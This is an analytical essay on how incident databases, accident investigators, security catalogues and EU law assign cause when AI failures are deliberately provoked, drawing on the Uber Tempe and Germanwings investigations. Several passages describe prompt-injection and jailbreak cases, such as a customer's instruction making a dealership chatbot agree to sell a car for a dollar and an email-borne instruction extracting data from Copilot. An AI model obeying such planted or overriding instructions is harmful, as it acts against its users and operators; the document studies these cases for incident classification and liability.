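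That is reassuring, but the pages were general explainers that did not describe the harms participants judged. A coder might still judge an incident differently after reading "the chatbot agreed to sell a car" than after reading "a customer got the chatbot to agree". Hou and colleagues included a user who deliberately ran a misinformation campaign with AI, but averaged the responses with those for five other cases.

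### Language models as coders

A language model can code every incident by the same instructions, but it may not judge as people do. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares models with people on vignettes about patients whose smoking, drinking or other habits had damaged their health. Models that reason before answering came close to people's ratings of how responsible the patients were for their disease, but models with and without such reasoning blamed the patients much less than people did. The two judgements can differ because, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, mitigating information can reduce blame even when responsibility remains. Smokers are a poor proxy for people who jailbreak chatbots, but a model with the same leniency towards users could understate their part in a provoked failure.

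MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more direct test. Two reviewers with AI research backgrounds independently coded ten incidents, using only the reports and the instructions that the tracker gives its language model. They then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus. The team compared eight language models against that consensus.

Each incident had three causal codes, for a total of 30 ratings. The team measured the share of ratings on which two coders chose exactly the same value. On the causal codes, all eight models matched the consensus more often than the two reviewers had matched each other before their discussion, and by a clear margin.

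This comparison favours the models. Suppose a code has two possible values, each reviewer independently gets it right 80% of the time, and their discussion always produces the right answer. The reviewers will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A model that is also right 80% of the time will match the consensus 80% of the time. It appears to beat the human score of 68% but is no more accurate than either reviewer. A fairer test would compare each model with reviewers who had no part in the consensus.

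Exact matches also include agreement by luck. Two coders who ignored the reports and picked codes at random, in the proportions found in the whole database, would agree on the main cause 58% of the time and on intent about half the time. MIT corrected for chance when it measured agreement on the severity of harm, but not for the causal codes. On severity, the reviewers scored only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Combining the three causal codes could also hide disagreement about who caused a risk, because coders might easily agree about when it arose.

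The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents to see how often it repeated its answers. Averaged over all five of the tracker's taxonomies, this self-consistency ranged from 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6. Low consistency is a problem because an incident's code could change whenever somebody reran the program. High scores are weaker evidence of quality, since a model that answered "AI" every time would be perfectly consistent.

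#### Agreement and validity

Even perfect agreement would not show that the codes are valid, meaning that they measure what readers think they measure. The reviewers and the models followed the same instructions. If those instructions do not specify whose intent to record, everyone may record the developer's, agree completely and still leave out the user who wanted the failure. They also read the same reports, so if a journalist left out the jailbreak, no coder could record it.

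The pilot shows that clearer instructions can help. Four of the eight models initially did worse than chance at assigning risk levels under the EU AI Act. After the team added five clarifications to the instructions, Opus 4.6 did at least as well as the human reviewers. Because the team developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, the improvement may be smaller on new ones, and MIT plans to check this on incidents it has set aside. An easy next step would be to try adding a sentence about whose intent to record.

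The pilot provides very little evidence about provoked failures. The team chose one incident from each of seven types of risk and a second from each of the three most common types, so only two of the ten came from "Malicious actors & misuse". Those two supply six of the 30 causal ratings. A model could get both the main cause and the intent wrong in both incidents and still match the consensus on 26 of 30 ratings, or 87%. Coding both incidents correctly would also be weak evidence of reliability, since a model that is right only half the time would do so a quarter of the time.

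That type of risk also doesn't reliably include provoked failures, since Tay and the one-dollar Tahoe are listed under other types. Researchers would have to select provoked failures on purpose to learn how well a model codes them. They could also write two versions of the same report, one with the jailbreak and one without, and see whether the codes change.

MIT suggests that future models could score each category's relevance instead of choosing only one. A jailbreak could then score highly for both "Human" and "AI" in the entity field. When Brown ordered the hack, Carro and Lagnado's participants scored both him and the AI, giving him 82 for cause and the AI 62. A form that allowed only one answer would have recorded only Brown.

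## How accident investigators assign cause, and what they do with deliberate acts

Accident investigators must decide what kind of cause to look for before they collect any evidence, and this decision limits what they can find. They start from an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and follow a method that turns those assumptions into steps.

Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) surveyed the main investigation methods for Sweden's nuclear regulator in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* and concluded that nobody can begin an investigation with a completely open mind. An investigator who uses root cause analysis tends to find definite causes, while one who thinks in terms of layered defences tends to find weaknesses that existed long before the accident. They also describe finding causes as a psychological process rather than a logical one. Carro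 and Lagnado's bank-hack experiments are consistent with this, since the way a story described the AI changed how people judged the user.

### Three accident models

The simplest model treats an accident as a chain of events, each of which triggers the next. A hostile act fits easily into a chain, but its importance depends on the method, so two investigators could agree about every event and still name different causes. In Sequentially Timed Events Plotting, the accident begins with the action that turned a normal process into an accident. For the one-dollar Tahoe, that would be Chris Bakke's instruction to the chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said. In root cause analysis, the investigator looks for deficiencies in a safety management system that, once corrected, would prevent similar accidents. Bakke was not part of anyone's safety management, so he could not be a root cause,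 but Fullpath's failure to restrict the chatbot to car business could be.

Change analysis, another method of this type, compares the accident with what happened before or what people expected, so the result depends on which comparison the investigator chooses. If the investigator compares Bakke's conversation with an ordinary customer's, the difference is his instruction, but comparing Fullpath's chatbot with one that ignores such instructions shows a difference in the software.

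In 1990 the British psychologist James Reason proposed a model of layered defences, which he compared to slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are mistakes that people make on the day. Others are latent conditions, such as poor training or bad design, that can go unnoticed for years. A hostile outsider is a hazard that the slices should stop, so is not part of any slice. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which builds on Reason's model, has four levels: an operator's unsafe acts, preconditions such as fatigue, unsafe supervision, and the influence of the organisation. A pilot who crashes on purpose fits awkwardly under unsafe acts, and a hijacker has no obvious place in the system.

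The Swiss cheese model leads investigators to ask why the defences failed, which is useful after an attack. Its weakness is that the holes seem to line up by chance, whereas an attacker looks for them. Suppose a system has three independent defences, each of which misses one hazard in ten. A random hazard gets past all three once in a thousand times:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

An attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts will probably get through at least once:

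1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A real attacker could do even better by learning from each failure or finding one trick that defeats all three defences. A system's record in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist a persistent attacker.

Nancy Leveson, an American engineer, treats safety as a problem of control. In her STAMP model (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when a system's controls do not cope with an outside disturbance, a failed component or a harmful interaction between components. Managers, regulators, operators and software all exercise control, and all depend on feedback about what the system is doing. In CAST, the investigation procedure Leveson built on this model, the investigator draws the whole control structure. The investigator then works out what each person or organisation in it had to control, what they did, and why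 it seemed reasonable at the time.

In this model, a hostile outsider counts as an outside disturbance, like a storm. In the Tahoe case, the dealership controlled the chatbot through instructions that Fullpath had given it. The chatbot should have simply answered customers' messages, but Bakke's message took control of it. Feedback to the dealership was also weak, since its salesperson knew little about the prank. Prompt injection involves the same loss of control, but through a web page or an email instead of the user's own message.

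STAMP describes these failures better than a chain of events does, because it includes who should have controlled whom. But an attacker, unlike a storm, can study the controls and adapt to them. An investigator who treats an attacker as just another disturbance may recommend a fix that the attacker soon gets around.

The more elaborate methods take more work, and not every incident justifies it. Hollnagel and Speziali sort systems by how quickly trouble in one part spreads to others, which they call coupling, and by how easy the system is to describe. None of the seven methods they compared was designed for a loosely coupled system that is hard to describe. The dealership's chatbot was arguably such a system, because nobody could fully describe how its language model would respond, and its promises had no effect unless a salesperson acted on them. An AI agent that can send email and make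 payments is just as hard to describe but much more tightly coupled, so its failures are better candidates for a method like STAMP.

Specialists disagree about how often investigators need such methods. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, has published the view that linear models are no longer adequate for modern process plants. In its foreword to Hollnagel and Speziali's survey, the Swedish regulator thought simpler methods would be enough for most incidents at nuclear plants.

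### From the causes found to the causes fixed

*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined the assumptions in eight accident investigation manuals. All eight used what the paper calls complex linear models, in which several factors combine to produce an accident but causes still lead to effects in sequence. The manuals generally covered human, technical, organisational and informational factors. The paper concludes that the causes an investigation finds reflect its assumptions, and that each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix.

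The study examined manuals, and a good investigator may notice things that a manual leaves out. Still, AI coding schemes work much like these manuals. A coder who uses the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy looks for technical faults and finds them. A manual that lists "human" factors could put an attacker in the same category as a tired operator, just as the MIT taxonomy puts malice and carelessness together under "Human".

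The same researchers published a second study in 2010 on why investigators do not always fix what they find. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning, a healthcare safety organisation, the researchers interviewed 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden, who described a wide range of obstacles. Most had less to do with flawed thinking than with the kind of organisational factors that investigators often find behind accidents. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those with a practical remedy already available. The sample is too small and too local to show how common this is, but the habit is understandable because an investigator gains little by recommending something that nobody can do.

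Stopping at preventable causes is useful when a failure was provoked, because nobody can redesign the attacker and the investigator therefore moves on to the system. But which remedies are practical depends on who is investigating. Fullpath could add protections to its chatbot, but it could not retrain OpenAI's model. An investigator at Fullpath might therefore blame a missing filter, while one at OpenAI might blame the model's tendency to follow a user's latest instruction. The dealership could do little except reconsider its supplier. If a database collected all their conclusions, a count of causes would partly measure which repairs the investigating organizations were able to make.

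### One probable cause and several contributing factors

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last few seconds before the collision.

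The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking system could handle. Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator in such an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

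The Board's conclusion has a standard form, with a probable cause followed by contributing factors:

- **Probable cause:** the operator did not monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.
- **Contributing factors at Uber:** the company assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The Board attributed all of this to an inadequate safety culture.
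- **Further contributing factors:** Herzberg, whose blood contained drugs that can impair judgement, crossed away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

The operator comes first in this list, but the Board found that long distraction is a typical effect of automation complacency, so one of the contributing factors helps explain the probable cause. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that the Board approved the probable cause by three votes to none, yet its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. The Board addressed its recommendations to Uber, the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona and an association of motor vehicle administrators.

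A database with a single field for the main cause would record only the probable cause, that the driver had looked at her phone. It would omit the rest of the report, which contains most of what Uber could change. For example, Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and made them available again after the crash.

The Board's treatment of Herzberg would suit a provoked failure, although nobody provoked the Tempe crash. She did something that Arizona law forbade and that Uber's system handled badly. The Board recorded her action as a contributing factor and still criticised Uber for failing to manage the system's known limits. An investigator could similarly find that the probable cause of the Tahoe incident was that the software let a customer's instruction override the dealership's, with Bakke's deliberate instruction as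 a contributing factor. Another investigator might reverse the two. Either finding would be more informative than "AI", because it would include both the provocation and the weakness it exploited.

The Board says that it does not assign fault or blame, although Insurance Journal reported in a headline that it had faulted both Uber and the driver. Annex 13 of the international civil aviation convention, which covers accident investigation, applies the same principle to aviation worldwide. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the rule that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability."

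American law supports this principle in part. In a civil claim for damages, neither side may use any part of a Board report related to the accident, although the Board's factual reports may be admissible. McGregor thinks the fear of such use in lawsuits keeps AI companies from sharing candid accounts of their own failures. No comparable rule protects an entry in the AI Incident Database, and a company has good reason to care whether a coder names it as the cause.

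### When an accident becomes a crime

The Board's investigations normally take priority over those of other federal agencies, and its rules, which FindLaw reproduces, give it the first right of access to wreckage. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the Board must give up its priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The handover can therefore happen before anyone has proved a crime or identified a suspect. The Board may still continue its own investigation.

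In practice, accident investigators may do very little with a deliberate act. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on American Airlines Flight 11, which hijackers flew into the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, states that the Board did not determine a probable cause and would not issue a report, because the attacks were under the FBI's jurisdiction. The record has no entries for the weather or the pilots' flying hours. But its list of findings contains one item, "HIJACKING - PERFORMED - PASSENGER", marked C, the Board's code for a cause. A researcher would therefore find a cause in the coded findings but not under probable cause.

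The record also lists 92 deaths, all on the aircraft, and marks injuries on the ground as not applicable, so it would badly mislead anyone who used it to measure the harm. Other bodies investigated the attacks in detail, and the lessons ended up outside the accident database. The Board's technical staff helped the FBI, and the National Security Archive, which obtained the staff's studies, notes that the 9/11 Commission relied on them for basic facts and timelines.

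Handing an accident to the police can also delay or stop the safety investigation, leaving people to fly without its findings. The law firm DAC Beachcroft calls parallel criminal or judicial proceedings the most common reason for late final reports on air accidents, because some countries suspend the safety investigation or restrict access to evidence until the case is over.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency responsible for Annex 13, changed the annex in March 2026. ICAO (2026) says the new standards will keep investigations from being halted or compromised by conflicts of interest, a concern that followed recent accidents with suspected deliberate causes. A country may delegate its investigation to another country or a regional body, or invite outside observers. According to ICAO slides, the changes apply from 23 November 2028.

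### Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 to 100 feet. He kept the door locked while someone outside knocked and then struck it. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

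After the Germanwings A320 crash, France's air accident agency, the BEA, suspected a deliberate act once it had the cockpit voice recording. European law required the agency to pass the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities immediately but allowed it to continue its own investigation, which it did. In an early statement on its page *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, the BEA announced that it would study "systemic weaknesses", including how cockpit doors lock and how airlines and regulators detect psychological problems.

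BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) begins its statement of causes with the co-pilot's "deliberate and planned action". It then adds that the system for certifying pilots as medically fit failed to keep him from flying. He did not report the decline in his health, and the system relied on pilots to do so between annual examinations.

#### Medical confidentiality

The co-pilot had an episode of severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if the depression returned. He began to show symptoms again in December 2014 and consulted several doctors. Two weeks before the crash, one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Doctors gave him sick notes, some of which he never passed on to Germanwings. None of the doctors informed the authorities.

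The investigators looked into why the co-pilot and his doctors had kept quiet. Reporting his illness could have ended his career. His insurance would have made a single payment of about €60,000, roughly the cost of his training, but would not have replaced his income. German doctors could go to prison for up to a year for breaching confidentiality. The law allowed a breach to avert an "imminent danger", but did not define the term for cases like this. The BEA's survey of doctors found that such uncertainty makes them cautious, partly because they fear legal action. In Canada, Israel and Norway, by contrast, doctors must report a pilot whose health threatens public safety.

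The investigators issued eleven recommendations. They asked European authorities and the World Health Organization to set clear rules on when doctors must report a patient, and to protect doctors who do. They also wanted airlines to reduce the financial cost of losing a licence, and regulators to define when a pilot may fly on antidepressants under medical supervision, so that depressed pilots would have less reason to hide their illness. They did not recommend intensive psychiatric tests for every pilot. Specialists told them that sudden psychosis is rare and impossible to predict, that a patient can fake good health, and that such tests would ground pilots who were fit to fly.

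A safeguard against illness had also failed to protect against a deliberate act. Regulators accept up to about a 1% annual risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. But the second pilot cannot take over if locked out of the cockpit, and may not be able to prevent a deliberate act even when present. The BEA therefore suggested a target at least a hundred times stricter, 0.01%, for mental disorders that could lead a pilot to endanger the aircraft on purpose. It admitted that this target might be hard to reach.

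#### Cockpit doors

After the attacks of September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors strong enough to keep out an intruder. The doors helped against intruders, but they also meant that nobody could break in to stop the co-pilot. The BEA found that regulators had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit, and that a door cannot deal with threats from both inside and outside.

The investigators considered several changes, such as a fingerprint lock for the crew, a key that a departing pilot could carry, and a door placed behind the toilet so that pilots could stay in the secure area. They concluded that these ideas would either weaken security or add cost with little security benefit. They judged an attack from outside to be the greater threat and did not recommend changing the design. They saw some value in a rule requiring two people in the cockpit at all times, which European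 regulators had recommended soon after the crash, but warned that the second person could bring new security risks.

In this case the investigators found a contributing condition and chose not to recommend changing it. The report gives their reasons, so a reader who thinks they misjudged the threat can challenge those reasons. If they had recorded only "pilot suicide" as the cause, that reader would not know they had considered the door.

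### The airline industry's figures for 2015

Germanwings was one of two deliberate losses of airliners that the International Air Transport Association (IATA), an airline trade body, left out of its accident figures for 2015. The other was Metrojet Flight 9268, which crashed in Egypt in October after a suspected terrorist attack. IATA (2016) gives enough information to compare the results with and without them:

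| 2015 | Without the two acts | With them | Yearly average, 2010–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 136 | 510 | 504 |
| Fatal events | 4 | 6 | 17.6 |
| Jet losses that killed passengers | 0 | 2 | 6.4 |

Deaths in 2015 were 73% below the average without the two flights and 1% above it with them. The number of fatal events was well below average either way, because each of the two acts killed many people at once. Airlines therefore operated more safely in 2015, but a count of everyone who died on airliners has to include the two flights.

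Even this comparison is not quite fair. If IATA compiled the average under the same rule, it leaves out earlier deliberate acts such as the 2014 shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which killed 298 people. Including those deaths would raise the five-year average to about 564, and 2015 would again be a better year than usual. Anyone who adds provoked failures to one year's count must also add them to the years used for comparison.

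IATA also gave different reasons for the exclusions at different times. Its February press release classified both losses as deliberate acts of unlawful interference. IATA's *Safety Report 2015* (2016), issued in April, says the organisation treats such acts as "security issues, not safety issues". But the report excludes Metrojet because the facts were still uncertain, and Germanwings because it did not meet the accident criteria. The Metrojet decision was provisional, yet the same report calls 136 the lowest number of deaths in ten years. If investigators had ultimately attributed the Metrojet crash to a mechanical fault, that number would have risen by more than 200.

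Still, IATA named the two flights and published both death totals, so readers can check the effect of the exclusion. AI databases could do the same for provoked failures. For example, a filter for safety tests would have made the count of harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm easier to interpret.

### A poisoner and a packaging rule

In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that someone had laced with cyanide. The drug was not defective, and no court has convicted anyone of the killings. That November, the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring tamper-resistant packaging for most over-the-counter medicines, so that customers could see whether somebody had opened a package.

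The regulator could write this rule without knowing who the poisoner was or what they wanted, but it had to know that someone had tampered with the capsules on purpose. If investigators had traced the cyanide to an accident at the factory, the natural remedy would have been better quality control, and a sealed bottle would have protected nobody. Similarly, after a provoked AI failure, engineers need a record of the deliberate input more than a record of the motive.

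### What AI databases cannot copy

The most useful practice to adopt from these investigations is to record a deliberate act as a cause and then keep asking why the system allowed it to do so much harm. This takes little effort, since a coder only has to fill in a second field and write a few sentences. Most of what made the Tempe and Germanwings findings convincing is much harder to reproduce.

The investigators had access to unpublished evidence. The BEA knew to the second when the co-pilot changed the altitude and when someone struck the door. The NTSB had video of where Uber's operator was looking. It also learned of 37 earlier crashes and other incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but in one case the operator had to take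 control to avoid a head-on crash. Arizona's authorities told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies testing such cars. A database that depends on news reports would probably have missed most of the earlier incidents, and so the evidence that the fatal crash followed many others.

When a chatbot fails, companies hold nearly all the equivalent evidence and choose what to release. After the Tahoe prank, Fullpath published its own count of failed attempts, and a journalist saw some of the logs. An investigator with the NTSB's powers could have demanded all the logs, checked how Fullpath counted an attempt, and found out whether anyone had complained before Bakke posted his screenshot.

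The independence of an investigation also matters. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that countries with a special interest in an accident, such as those whose citizens died in it, can send experts to visit the scene and see the factual information. Australia, Israel and Japan did so after the Germanwings crash. Users harmed by a prompt injection have no similar right to examine the model or its logs.

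Aviation's record of accident investigation is less complete than its reputation suggests. Members of IATA's accident classification group found reports for only about 300 of the roughly 1,000 accidents in the previous decade, and considered many of those reports poor. Legal powers to investigate do not guarantee proper investigations, so a reporting law for AI could still leave large gaps if the responsible agency lacked staff or technical knowledge.

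Aviation's practice of handing deliberate acts to criminal investigators would work badly for AI failures. Airlines made 37.6 million flights in 2015 and suffered two losses that IATA classed as deliberate, so police and safety investigators could examine each one at length. Fullpath's chatbot faced thousands of attempts at misuse, mostly from people having fun, and it would make no sense to call the police for each. The American test of an "intentional criminal act" would also miss many of the provocations that matter most for safety, including those by journalists and testers, who intend the failure but commit no crime.

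## When provocation excuses the maker: security practice and law

Accident investigators can hand a deliberate act over to the police. Software security teams face hostile acts every day, so they assume that somebody will attack, and they record the weakness as a fault in the product. Courts often start instead by holding the person who deliberately did the harm responsible, and the company that made the harm possible may owe nothing.

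### The flaw and the attacker in separate records

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue of known flaws in software and hardware, launched in 1999 by the American non-profit MITRE. Each record gives a flaw a number, lists the affected products and versions, and describes what an attacker could do with it. Records have no field for who has exploited the flaw or why. Microsoft's record for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that let an instruction hidden in an email extract data from Copilot, describes a command injection in Copilot. It therefore places the fault in Copilot, even though an attacker has to supply the command.

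MITRE's companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts flaws into types. One of the best known is SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the website runs them. Its official name begins "improper neutralization", which describes the programmer's omission rather than the intruder's action. In 2024 MITRE added a similar class, CWE-1427, for software that builds prompts in which a language model can't tell the user's text from the developer's directions. Chris Bakke's instruction to the dealership's chatbot exploited this kind of weakness.

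This practice makes sense because one repair stops every attacker who relies on the same flaw, including unknown ones. It also separates cause from blame. Companies publish CVE records about their own products partly because most software licences disclaim liability, so they can admit a flaw without expecting to pay for it.

CVE and CWE are no help to someone who wants to know what happened in a particular attack. For that, many security teams use VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, which Verizon developed for its yearly reports on data breaches. A VERIS coder records four things separately: the actor, the action, the asset affected and the attribute harmed, meaning the asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The coder can enter several actors and actions for one incident, give each actor a motive, and add the CVE number of any flaw the intruder used.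 Four events involving AI might look like this:

| Event | Actor and motive | Action | Asset | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's hidden email makes an office assistant leak files | External, financial | Hacking | Office assistant | Confidentiality |
| An employee knowingly pastes client data into a banned chatbot | Internal, convenience | Misuse | Client data | Confidentiality |
| An employee sends an AI summary to the wrong client | Internal, none | Error | Client data | Confidentiality |
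| Bakke gets a one-dollar car offer | External, fun | Hacking, at a stretch | Dealership's chatbot | Integrity |

The MIT taxonomy's "Human" value would group the first three actors together. A coder using VERIS can distinguish malice from carelessness by the action and the motive, without having to decide whether the attacker or the software was the main cause. However, "misuse" in VERIS means abuse of access that an organisation has granted to an insider or partner. A member of the public who jailbreaks a chatbot has therefore not committed misuse in this sense, though a company's lawyers may use the word more broadly.

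AI has rough counterparts to all of these records, but some hold few entries or little detail. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, sort the available sources by whether they describe weaknesses, incidents or attackers' methods. The AI Vulnerability Database, the closest AI equivalent to CVE, had only 40 public vulnerability entries and ten public reports when they looked. One of the ten reports concerns a model that judged the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently for different countries, a flaw that needs no attacker. MITRE's ATLAS describes attackers' methods. No one is required to link entries across sources, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that most records in the AI Incident Database contained little beyond the basic fields.

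### Which provocations developers pay to hear about

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, so its rules show which failures a company accepts as faults in its product. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic treat prompt injection much like any other attack, but they treat jailbreaks differently.

The bounty Google opened for its AI products in October 2025 covered planted instructions that make a product act against its user, such as an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. It excluded jailbreaks and objectionable answers, which Google asked people to report through the feedback buttons in its products. OpenAI's 2023 security bounty excludes jailbreaks unless they also affect security. In March 2026 OpenAI added a bounty for safety problems, which covers attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. It also excludes ordinary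 jailbreaks.

Both companies have a reasonable case for the distinction. A successful injection gives the attacker access to data or powers that belong to someone else, while a user who talks a chatbot into swearing gains no such access. There are also far too many jailbreaks to pay for one by one, and they often can't be fixed completely. A programmer can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model receives both through the same channel, so a fix usually makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

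The companies do pay for the jailbreaks that worry them most. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get its model to answer all ten questions in a set on biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic offered up to the same amount for a "universal" jailbreak, one that defeats its safeguards across all weapons questions. So a failure's exclusion from a bounty is poor evidence that the user is at fault, since the company may simply handle that kind of failure through a different team.

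OpenAI's 50% success threshold also shows that the usual idea of a software flaw fits these systems poorly. A given version of ordinary software either has a flaw or doesn't, whereas a model may sometimes obey a planted instruction and sometimes ignore the same one. An injection that works one time in ten would not qualify for the bounty, even though an attacker who sends it to a hundred inboxes can expect about ten successes.

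These programmes also matter in court, because a company that pays strangers to jailbreak its model will find it hard to argue that it did not expect jailbreak attempts.

### A free, deliberate and informed act

The but-for test identifies too many causes, so lawyers need a way to choose among them. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, two Oxford legal scholars, gave the classic answer in their 1959 book on causation in the law. If one person creates a danger and a second person exploits it by a free, deliberate and informed act, only the second person caused the harm. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a fire. The flames are about to die out when another man pours petrol on them just for mischief, so the second man caused the forest fire that follows.

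They thought this rule reflected how people ordinarily talk about causes, and experiments give some support to that view. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people favored deliberate human acts over natural events when choosing causes, and rated intentional and foreseeable acts as more causal than unintentional ones.

Under Hart and Honoré's rule, Bakke caused the chatbot's offer because his act was free, deliberate and informed. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page also meets all three conditions. The person who asks an assistant to summarise that page does not know about the instructions, so their request does not break the causal chain. An act under threat is not free, and courts have long doubted that a child or a person in acute mental distress acts freely in the relevant sense. The rule does not fit the model's own contribution, because Hart and Honoré were writing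 about human beings.

Courts recognise an exception to this rule where the first person had a duty to guard against the very act that occurred. Without it, nearly every jailbreak and prompt injection would excuse the developer. In an English case of 1948, a decorator working alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the decorator still had to pay, because preventing theft was the reason for locking the door. The American Law Institute's widely used summary of accident law states the same principle: if conduct is careless because somebody might act in a certain way, that act does not excuse the careless person, even if it is a crime.

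The House of Lords went further in Reeves, a 1999 case about a man who killed himself in a London police cell. The police knew he was a suicide risk, although the doctor who examined him at the station had found no mental illness. The police argued that his own deliberate act had caused his death. The judges held that this act could not excuse the officers, because their duty was to prevent it. But they recognised both the act and the officers' failure as causes, and halved the damages because the man shared responsibility.

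Foreseeability alone does not create such a duty. A kitchen knife manufacturer can foresee stabbings, but nobody expects it to sell knives that cannot stab, because no reasonable design change would prevent the crime and leave the knife useful. The case against a developer is therefore stronger when the abuse was foreseeable and the developer left out an available safeguard.

A provider might argue under the EU's reporting rules that nobody foresaw a particular jailbreak. That argument is unlikely to help much in court, because courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. By that standard, jailbreaks have been foreseeable since the first months of ChatGPT.

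### Foreseeable misuse in European law

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of intended use. Article 3 defines such misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The reference to "other systems" could cover some prompt injections in which no user misbehaved, such as when an AI agent reads malicious instructions in another program's output.

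A newer part of the Act applies the idea much more precisely. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions under which it applies. A provider breaks the rule if making such images is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the rule if all of the following are true:

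- the system's design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"
- producing them takes no significant technical modification
- the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported

Under the Act, a deployer, who gives the system its instructions, breaks the rule only by using it for the purpose of making such material, whereas a maker's breach depends on the system's design. The maker and deployer can both be in breach over the same picture.

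The conditions also separate kinds of provocation that incident databases group together. A one-off result after hours of trying is not reproducible. Someone who downloads a model and retrains it has made a technical modification, which may excuse the provider, but typing a prompt changes nothing in the system. A new jailbreak might not show that the safeguards were inadequate. Once people have reported it, though, the provider has to correct it, so the same prompt counts more against the provider a month later.

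The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for purely personal purposes, so making such pictures for personal use is a matter for criminal law. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* invites comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so the meaning of "reliably" and "reproducible" is not yet settled.

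#### Who pays when a stranger interferes

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products lets injured people claim compensation, which fines do not provide. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Claims based on fault or on a contract remain available under national law.

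Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, but a court may reduce or refuse compensation when the victim's own fault contributed. Suppose a criminal plants an instruction that makes a defective home assistant switch off the heating, and the owner suffers injuries assessed at €100,000. The manufacturer owes the full amount. If the owner had ignored a security update and a court put their share of the fault at 30%, the manufacturer would owe €70,000.

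The manufacturer may then try to recover the money from the attacker under national law. The Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, also left that claim to national law. Attackers are often impossible to find, so in practice Article 13 mostly decides whether the victim or the manufacturer bears the loss.

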